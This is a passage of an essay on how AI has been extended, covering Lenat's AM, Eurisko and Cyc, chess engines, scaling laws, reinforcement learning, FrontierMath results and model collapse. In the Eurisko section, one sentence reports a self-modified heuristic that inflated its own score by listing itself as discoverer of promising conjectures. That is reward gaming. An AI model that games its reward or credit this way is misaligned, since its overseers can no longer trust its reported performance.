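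After a while, though, AM produced little but elementary arithmetic. Lenat estimated that a typical discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If that is right, the number of discoveries is roughly equal to the number of heuristics. AM could not invent heuristics, and when Lenat added some by hand, it made a few more discoveries and stalled again.

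It is also unclear how much of the mathematics AM really discovered. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that the thesis did not describe the program well enough for anyone to reproduce it, and Lenat never published the code. He conceded that the programming language had helped. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp, and a small change to one that defines a useful mathematical function often produces another. Lenat had therefore put more knowledge of mathematics into the program than he had realised.

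Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could alter its own heuristics. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Most of the other players entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles, and it won. Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had gone through the results every morning, removing bad heuristics and adding others, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. Some of the program's changes to itself were useless or harmful. One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared.

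Eurisko eventually stopped making progress too. Lenat concluded that 100 hand-written heuristics might yield 1,000 new rules, while 100 heuristics about heuristics might yield 1,000 heuristics and, through them, 10,000 rules. Each extra level multiplied the yield by ten, but a person had to write the top level, and the yield was always finite. A finite yield could still be enough to get from human-level AI to AI+, but Eurisko used up its yield far below the human level.

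### Cyc

Lenat thought that people don't get stuck like this because they can draw analogies from a huge store of common sense. For example, a doctor can get the idea of surrounding an infection with antibiotics from the way an army surrounds an enemy. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write this common sense down. Two years later, McCarthy remarked that nobody knew how to build a general database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

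Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, summarises Lenat's basic idea as encoding knowledge in statements of logic and then finding ways to piece them together to derive conclusions. Lenat himself explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat* that a formal language makes it possible for a mechanical procedure to reach the same conclusions that a person would reach from the same information. In slightly simplified notation, two of Cyc's assertions might be:

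(isa Socrates Human)

(implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X))

The first means that Socrates is a human, and the second that if anything is a human, it is mortal. To find out whether Socrates is mortal, the program looks for a rule that ends in "?X is mortal", puts Socrates in place of ?X, and checks whether Socrates is a human. Many assertions hold only by default. Cyc can infer that Pingu flies from the fact that Pingu is a bird, but it drops this conclusion if somebody adds that Pingu is a penguin. Assertions also belong to contexts, so "Ronald Reagan is president" can be true for 1985 and false for today.

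A single rule can replace millions of assertions. Ten thousand groups of animals and plants form about 50 million pairs, and it would be hopeless to write a separate assertion for every pair with no members in common, such as mice and moose. It is enough to have one rule that two groups have no members in common unless the database lists one as part of the other. The number of assertions is therefore a poor measure of how much such a system can infer.

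But somebody still has to think of the rule. In an early version, Cyc's assertions implied that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted. Its builders had specified that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue needs to keep its shape. The bottleneck is worse for Cyc than for XCON, because XCON's programmers could ask experts about their speciality, while common sense consists largely of things that people never need to say.

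In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, which they thought would take 150 person-years. Cyc was then supposed to know enough to learn by reading, and later by doing its own experiments. According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million assertions. That is about 13 times the planned labour, and Cyc still could not learn by itself. The plan and the result are not directly comparable, because the builders soon decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out rather than what they contain. But Lenat's later forecasts also failed. In 2001 he expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007 and to know everything that humanity knows by 2011.

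If the knowledge already in Cyc had made it easier to add more, new assertions should have become much cheaper. They may have become about seven times cheaper after 2015, but by then Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, was doing a lot of work for commercial customers. That work could explain the drop, since a bank's written rules are easier to encode than what everybody knows about statues.

More knowledge also made inference slower. Cyc's most general inference program had to search through so many assertions that the builders wrote more than 1,100 specialised programs for particular kinds of problem. By 2007 they had found that the system ran faster with the general program switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off permanently. So the builders had to write more inference programs by hand, as well as more assertions.

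Cyc did have some practical use, though. Its developers worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a doctor asking for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation. Cyc was supposed to find them and explain its reasoning for each. Lenat later said that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of those used in answering the queries were already in Cyc. If so, much of the earlier work was reusable, as a supporter of direct programming would predict. But searching medical records requires far less than general intelligence, and Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, but also criticises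 Cycorp's secrecy, which means outsiders can't be sure how far Cyc got.

Marcus nevertheless joined Lenat in defending the approach. In their 2023 paper *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, they argued that a trustworthy system must be able to reason through many steps and show where each conclusion comes from. They said Cyc can do this, while LLMs produce fluent text that is often false. They proposed combining the two, so that Cyc would check the LLM's statements, and the LLM would suggest new assertions for Cyc and translate ordinary English into Cyc's language. Using an LLM for translation was a concession by Lenat, who had expected Cyc's common sense to solve the problem of understanding language.

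Lenat also used to argue that no system could learn common sense without starting from a large stock of hand-written knowledge. One of his favourite tests was the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that only background knowledge can resolve. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. By 2019 a language model was getting about 90 per cent of a standard set of these right, without anything like Cyc's database. This result is evidence against the claim that people must first write the common sense down. It doesn't prove that the model reasons reliably, and Lenat and Marcus's criticism on that point may stand.

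Cycorp is still in business and now advertises Cyc as "Machine Reasoning AI" for hospital operations and supply chains. Some people also support combining Cyc with newer methods. In *Linas Labor*, published in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, Knees (2026) called writing Cyc's rules a labour of Sisyphus but suggested that it could now be the key to more accurate AI models. John Sowa (2026), who has worked for decades on representing knowledge in logical form and knew Lenat well, prefers to derive the knowledge from existing sources instead of coding it by hand.

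### Past the human level in chess

In chess, direct programming surpassed the best human player. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores each position it reaches with an evaluation function. The simplest function counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a player who has won a knight for two pawns is 1 point ahead. Programmers then add terms for factors such as king safety and the arrangement of the pawns. The program chooses the move that leads to the best position it can reach against the opponent's best replies.

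IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its designers had built it to recognise about 8,000 features of a position, and it could examine some 200 million positions a second. In the following decades, programs with hand-written evaluation became far stronger than any human, even on ordinary computers. One of them was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers improve by proposing changes and testing them in thousands of games.

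These tests explain how people could write a program that plays better than they do. XCON's programmers relied on experts to tell them when the program was wrong, which experts can no longer do once the program is better than they are. A chess programmer can instead check whether the new version wins more games than the old one, and keep the change if it does, even if nobody understands why it helped. The same would be possible in any field where results are quick and easy to judge. General intelligence has no comparably quick and easy test, so chess gives only limited support to the idea that people could take a hand-written system from the human level to AI+.

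Even in chess, machine learning overtook hand-written evaluation. In 2018 Yu Nasu published a design for a small neural network that could quickly evaluate positions in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and others adapted it for the chess program Stockfish. The version released in September 2020 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor. In 2023 Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether.

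Stockfish still relied on human knowledge after it adopted neural networks. The early networks learned from positions that Stockfish had scored with its hand-written evaluation, and people still write the part of the program that looks ahead. Developers were still finding small gains in the hand-written evaluation, but they replaced it because the network brought a larger gain in one step than years of adding and adjusting terms probably would have.

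### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought such successes in a narrow field tell us little about general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he accused AI researchers of taking early success as evidence that they would succeed in the end. He took the idea from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and liked to illustrate it with his brother Stuart's remark that one might as well say the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing a taller tree would bring the monkey nearer the moon, but no tree could get it there.

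XCON is a small example of the mistake. John McDermott guessed that his 250 rules were about half of what he needed, which was reasonable given how well they handled simple orders. But 250 was a third of the number of rules the program had five months later and 4 per cent of the number it had in 1987, although by then it had to configure more kinds of machine. Most of the work was in handling special cases, and the early success gave little idea of how many there were.

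Early progress can also lead to eventual success. Dreyfus himself lost to a chess program at MIT in 1967, and thirty years later a much stronger program of the same general kind beat Kasparov. The first-step fallacy is only the mistake of assuming that early progress guarantees success. To show that hand-programming will stall, critics have to identify an obstacle.

Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly skill and familiarity with the world, and that nobody can turn it into a list of facts and rules, however long. Cyc's history is what one would expect if he was right, but also if common sense can be written down and takes several hundred million assertions. LLMs don't settle the question, because they acquire a good deal of common sense without anybody listing it. They do suggest that the obstacle lies in writing the knowledge by hand, rather than in getting it into a computer at all.

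Dreyfus's argument also applies to only part of what Chalmers says. It gives reason to doubt, as Chalmers did, that people will reach human-level AI by gradually improving hand-written programs. It does not show that a hand-written system would be hard to improve if it somehow reached that level.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern he finds in the history of AI, including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term. In the long run progress levels off, and the knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning and improves as more computation becomes available.

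His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If the computation that a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. Cyc's stock of assertions doubled about every six years, a rate that gives about a tenfold increase over the same period. Neither number measures intelligence, and a thousand times the computation may bring a much smaller gain in performance. But a method that depends on people's time has to make up for this difference, for example by getting far more out of each rule.

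Sutton's examples don't all fit the lesson equally well. Deep Blue's evaluation was full of human understanding of chess, though he presents the program as a victory for massive search over such understanding. XCON worked well because its rules made searching almost unnecessary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people still contribute their ingenuity, now by designing the networks. For example, people gave the networks used for images a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton could answer that designing a network once is much less work than writing millions of assertions.

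His claim that hand-written knowledge levels off is less well supported than his claim that other methods overtake it. XCON, Cyc and Stockfish's old evaluation were all still growing or improving when XCON became too hard to maintain, Cyc fell far behind schedule, and Stockfish's developers found something better. An AI system that writes code might make hand-written knowledge much less work to produce, since people would no longer have to write each rule. But if that system had learned to write code from data, the improvement would depend on machine learning as well as direct programming.

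## How has machine learning been extended so far?

Since about 2020, developers have extended machine learning in three main ways. They trained larger networks on more text, then added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and later let the finished models compute for longer before answering. Unlike the builders of XCON and Cyc, they did not have to write down what their systems should know.

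### Larger training runs

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the AI company DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They fitted the losses with the formula

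L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the additional loss from its limited training. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

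For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the compute rises a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The part of the loss above the floor halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again.

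These numbers are easier to picture as probabilities. Raising e to the power −L gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the token that came next. In the example, using a hundred times the compute raises this probability from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. The floor corresponds to 18.5 per cent, so the increase is close to half of the possible gain.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model in this example, which they called Chinchilla, to test their result against DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Both models took about the same compute to train. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99 for Gopher, so most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over 7 points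 more than Gopher.

An analysis from 2020 had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this equal scaling to α and β being nearly equal. The two terms then shrink at about the same rate, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly depends on the amount of compute.

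The published constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original paper had rounded β too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, the part of the loss above the floor in the same example falls by a little more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. The new fit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had actually used for Chinchilla, whereas their own constants implied about 70. The form of the formula stayed the same, but the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which changes any estimate of how far prediction can still improve.

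Scaling laws let developers forecast the performance of a large training run from smaller ones, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. DEC had no comparable way to predict how much the next thousand rules would improve XCON. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that such laws are observed regularities and may break down at scales nobody has tried.

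Exact forecasts are less reliable than the general trend. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the losses of larger runs rather poorly, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error far outside the fitted range to about a sixth in one test but hardly reduced it in another. Tuning also matters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, but its own carefully tuned runs followed such laws even at a few million parameters.

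Developers no longer aim only for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning might let a model do better than it could by imitation alone. It only needs a way to check the model's own solutions, which is easy for a sum with a known answer or for code that has to pass tests.

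In a typical training loop, the model receives a mathematics problem and writes, say, 16 solutions, each with its reasoning. A program checks each final answer and gives the solution a reward, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every solution gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The loop repeats thousands of times with other problems.

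Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how scores rise with the compute spent on this loop. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for most AI training), mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 problems from the training set, had the model try each of them 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted the share of right answers with the curve

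R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the score at the start, and Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises, and A is the ceiling it approaches. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) Suppose a model starts at 0.25, has a ceiling of 0.61, and B is 2. It reaches 0.43 at Cₘ, 0.54 at twice that compute, 0.59 at four times and 0.606 at ten times, after which any amount of further training would add less than 0.004.

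In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the model's performance up to 100,000. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing solutions of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

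The ceiling of 0.61 applies to the share of right answers on a set of mathematics problems, not to intelligence. That share cannot exceed 1, so any curve for it has to flatten somewhere. A measure with no upper limit can give a different result. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rated RL agents on the Elo scale used in chess and found that each time training compute was multiplied by the same factor, ratings rose by about the same number of points. Extrapolations stayed reliable up to a hundred times more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that Khatri and colleagues' curve also looks like this in its middle part, well before the ceiling. A short run therefore can't show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

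Developers could greatly increase RL training because they had started with so little. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, only 3.75 per cent of the compute used for the model's earlier training on text. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its model o3 as for o1.

### More computation per answer

A trained model can also do better, without any change to its parameters, by using more computation on each question. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. A 100-token answer therefore takes about 14 trillion operations, and writing 9,900 tokens of reasoning first increases the total a hundredfold. Because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, the model can break a problem into steps,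 detect a wrong step and try something else. This extra text is useful largely because RL training rewards whatever reasoning leads to right answers.

Repeated attempts are another way to use more computation. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

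Repeated attempts help less than they would if each were independent, because a model tends to fail on the same problems every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 96 per cent within four. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model solved 3.8 per cent of the problems in a reasoning task called BoxNet in one attempt and 34.0 per cent within 1,024. The model therefore used about a thousand times the computation to solve about nine times as many problems.

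A person or program must also recognise the successful attempt. For a mathematical proof, a proof checker such as Lean can do this by verifying every step. Business plans have no such checker, so a thousand attempts may be no more useful than one.

### Lower loss, higher reward and intelligence

Chalmers restricts his argument to intuitive measures of intelligence, and loss is not obviously one of them. Loss is an average over every token of the text, so a model can lower it by guessing names and punctuation better as well as by reasoning better.

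Lower loss has usually come with broader ability, but not in every respect. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in most MMLU subjects but worse in econometrics, formal logic, moral scenarios and college mathematics. In college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32 per cent and Gopher 37. According to the International AI Safety Report, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws. The report takes this as a sign that more scaling may not bring proportionate economic value, which is different from intelligence.

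RL may raise reward by giving a model new abilities, or only by making it use more often what it could already do. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL. Most commonly, the trained model solved more problems in one attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that it had become more reliable and less varied. On BoxNet, however, RL raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. Across 240 questions, one model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question after RL, down from 3.24. About one in eight of its answers after RL used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question, though the original model might have found it in further attempts.

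An increase in reliability may count for as much as a new ability. A mathematician who finds a proof on the first attempt seems much more intelligent than one who finds it once in a thousand attempts. But if RL can only select among approaches that the original model already had, its gains will run out unless the original model improves too.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Tier 4, its hardest part, consists of problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI suggested that some of them might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, and soon afterwards solved the last problem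 that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The scores in between rose step by step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 unpublished problems in one run and 8 over two runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives 19 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 31 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent. In May 2026 the AI co-mathematician, a system with no limit on calls to its models, solved 23 of the 48, or 48 per cent. On the corrected set, OpenAI reports 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8 per cent for its competitor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

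The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revision of June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 were unanswerable as written, nobody could have scored much above 62 per cent on the old set, so the revision may account for part of the jump from 48 to 83 per cent. It can't explain much of the whole rise, though, because a score of 5 per cent on the old set would have been only about 8 per cent without the faulty problems.

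Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the organisers also changed the test conditions in November 2025, giving models ten times as many tokens per problem after noticing that more and more of them were running out. Some of the later progress therefore comes from extra computation per answer, and nobody has separated this from the effects of larger models or more RL. Early scores may also have been slightly too low for trivial reasons. For example, connection errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, and it scored 2 per cent.

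A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems, with their solutions. If its models had learned these answers, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence against large-scale leakage in that model, but it doesn't cover Astra, whose 97.6 per cent comes from OpenAI's own table.

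Tier 4 also tests only part of what mathematicians do. Somebody else has chosen the question and knows the answer, and the model submits a result without a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write Tier 4, explains that each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. A lucky guess is therefore practically impossible, but a model can still reach the right number by an argument that a referee would reject.

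Open problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68 (3 per cent), and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test because companies tend to announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of tokens. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that they had also tried other major problems without success.

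In October 2026, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, with an average of three hours of computing per solution found, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, so the success rate is roughly 10 to 20 per cent if the proofs are correct. Many have Lean proofs, but three manuscripts without them have already been withdrawn.

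Within about a year, machine learning has carried mathematical ability past the level of a capable professional, which is important for Chalmers's argument. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch several hours, and the hardest take days, but no single researcher works in all the branches that the problems cover. However, mathematics, like chess, offers a reliable way to check results, which RL and repeated attempts depend on. The rise in Tier 4 scores is strong evidence that machine learning is extendible where such checks exist, but much weaker evidence about fields where they don't.

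### What people still have to design

To extend XCON, people had to write and test thousands of rules. To train a model ten times as large as Chinchilla on ten times as much text, they would change two numbers in the plan and could keep most of the training program. They would also have to find the text and do a lot of engineering to get so many chips to run together. But that work improves the model in every field at once, while a new XCON rule about cabinets improves only that part of its task.

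This improvement requires few new ideas but a lot of money. According to the International AI Safety Report, today's leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. At constant prices, using a hundred times as much computation would cost tens of billions and, by the formula, would only halve the avoidable loss. How "easily" people can improve such a method, in Chalmers's sense, therefore depends a good deal on how fast computation gets cheaper.

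Good design can also save a lot of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that a model trained on only 300 billion tokens, as Gopher was, would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this extra compute by noticing that developers were using too little text. In RL, if the fitted curves are right, a better training recipe can improve a model beyond the limit of what extra compute could achieve. The model with a ceiling of 0.52 would never have reached 0.61 through longer training, and someone had to discover that the arithmetic in its last layer was at fault.

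People also make many smaller decisions. Hoffmann and colleagues took 45 per cent of Chinchilla's training text from one collection of web pages, 30 per cent from books and 4 per cent from computer code. They also had to plan how the size of the training steps would shrink, and found that planning for a run more than 25 per cent too long made the model noticeably worse. Khatri and colleagues mostly combined techniques that others had invented, but needed hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to find out which were worth keeping.

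With RL, much of the human work has moved from writing solutions to writing problems and checking answers. Experts are not especially reliable at this either. The revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 per cent of its problems, although professional mathematicians had written and reviewed them. In a training set, a wrong answer key would reward wrong reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that AI helped find many of the FrontierMath errors, and that people then reviewed the problems it had flagged.

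## What could stop machine learning from going further?

Developers have extended machine learning with more text, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The text may run out, and the other two may become too expensive. Some critics think that a system that learns from human examples will never reach human level, or never surpass it, however much developers spend.

### Running out of text

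Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when language models would use up the stock of public human-written text. In the paper's current version, they expect the largest training sets to be about as big as that stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, because a model half the size can train on twice as much text with the same compute.

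Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text more than once. Companies rarely say how much of it they use. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, including some generated by earlier Qwen models.

If the scaling formula holds that far, running out of text would hardly limit how well models predict text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the avoidable loss from too little text was 0.075 for Chinchilla and would be 0.011 for a model trained on 300 trillion tokens. But these figures are averages over all kinds of text, so a model could predict ordinary sentences almost perfectly and still have learned little about a craft that people seldom write about.

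Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving models by training them to learn more from each token, by applying what they learn in fields with plenty of data to other fields, or by using synthetic data, which is text that models generate. Synthetic data is the most disputed of the three, because a model trained on another model's text may also learn that model's mistakes.

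### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that language models get worse when each one learns only from text written by the one before. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original text in every training set, the models got only slightly worse.

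A model that only counts words shows why this happens. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and the model generates a new text of 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, the next model, trained on that text, gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. Words go on disappearing until only one is left, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

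This would take a long time if chance were the only cause. In the word-counting model, the probability that two randomly drawn words differ falls by an average of 0.1 per cent per generation, so it halves only after about 690 generations. Real models deteriorate much sooner because they also make systematic errors, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse. The paper also examines the effect of the amount of text. If each word-counting model wrote twice as much as the one before, the total expected loss of variety would never exceed about 0.2 per cent.

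Developers don't have to throw the old data away, either. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data joins the real data instead of replacing it. In a simple regression problem, replacing the data every time makes the error after ten rounds ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulate, the error is never more than

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

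times as large, however many rounds there are.

Other researchers are less reassuring. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), one paper found that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another argued that accumulating data only delays it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists four things that researchers have called model collapse. An error can stay within a limit and still be larger than it would be with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated synthetic data made the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

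In these experiments, the models learn from whatever their predecessors wrote, but developers can discard bad output. If a model solves a quarter of a set of mathematics problems and a program keeps only the solutions with the right answer, the next model learns only from right answers, even though the first model was usually wrong. The checking program adds information that the first model lacked. RL on checkable problems also uses this information. Filtering and RL can therefore largely replace human text in mathematics and programming, but they work much less well in history or law, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

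### The price of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs less human text, but it may require a very large amount of computation for the ability it adds. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compared RL with longer reasoning, using OpenAI's benchmark results for its own models. He found that developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation per answer. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, quadrupling RL training improves results as much as doubling the computation per answer.

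At first, large increases in reinforcement learning (RL) added relatively little to the total compute used for training. RL for R1-Zero took only 3.75 per cent as much compute as training on text, so ten times as much RL would have raised the total by about a third. A hundred times as much would have made the total 4.6 times as large, and 10,000 times as much, more than 360 times as large. Ord therefore expects further RL increases on this scale to become impractical soon. Most later gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

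Developers also have a reason to keep paying for RL, because they pay for training once but for computation with every answer. Suppose the RL for a model costs $10 million and each answer costs one cent. Quadrupling the RL adds $30 million, while doubling the computation per answer adds one cent to the cost of each answer. By Ord's ratio, both bring the same gain, so the extra training is cheaper once people have asked more than 3 billion questions.

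The ratio may also improve, since it comes from particular models and training recipes. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model could surpass a smaller one while using a sixth as much RL compute. A model gains little from being allowed to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning if it has not learned to use them, so the fact that most of RL's benefit comes through longer reasoning does not show that RL contributes little.

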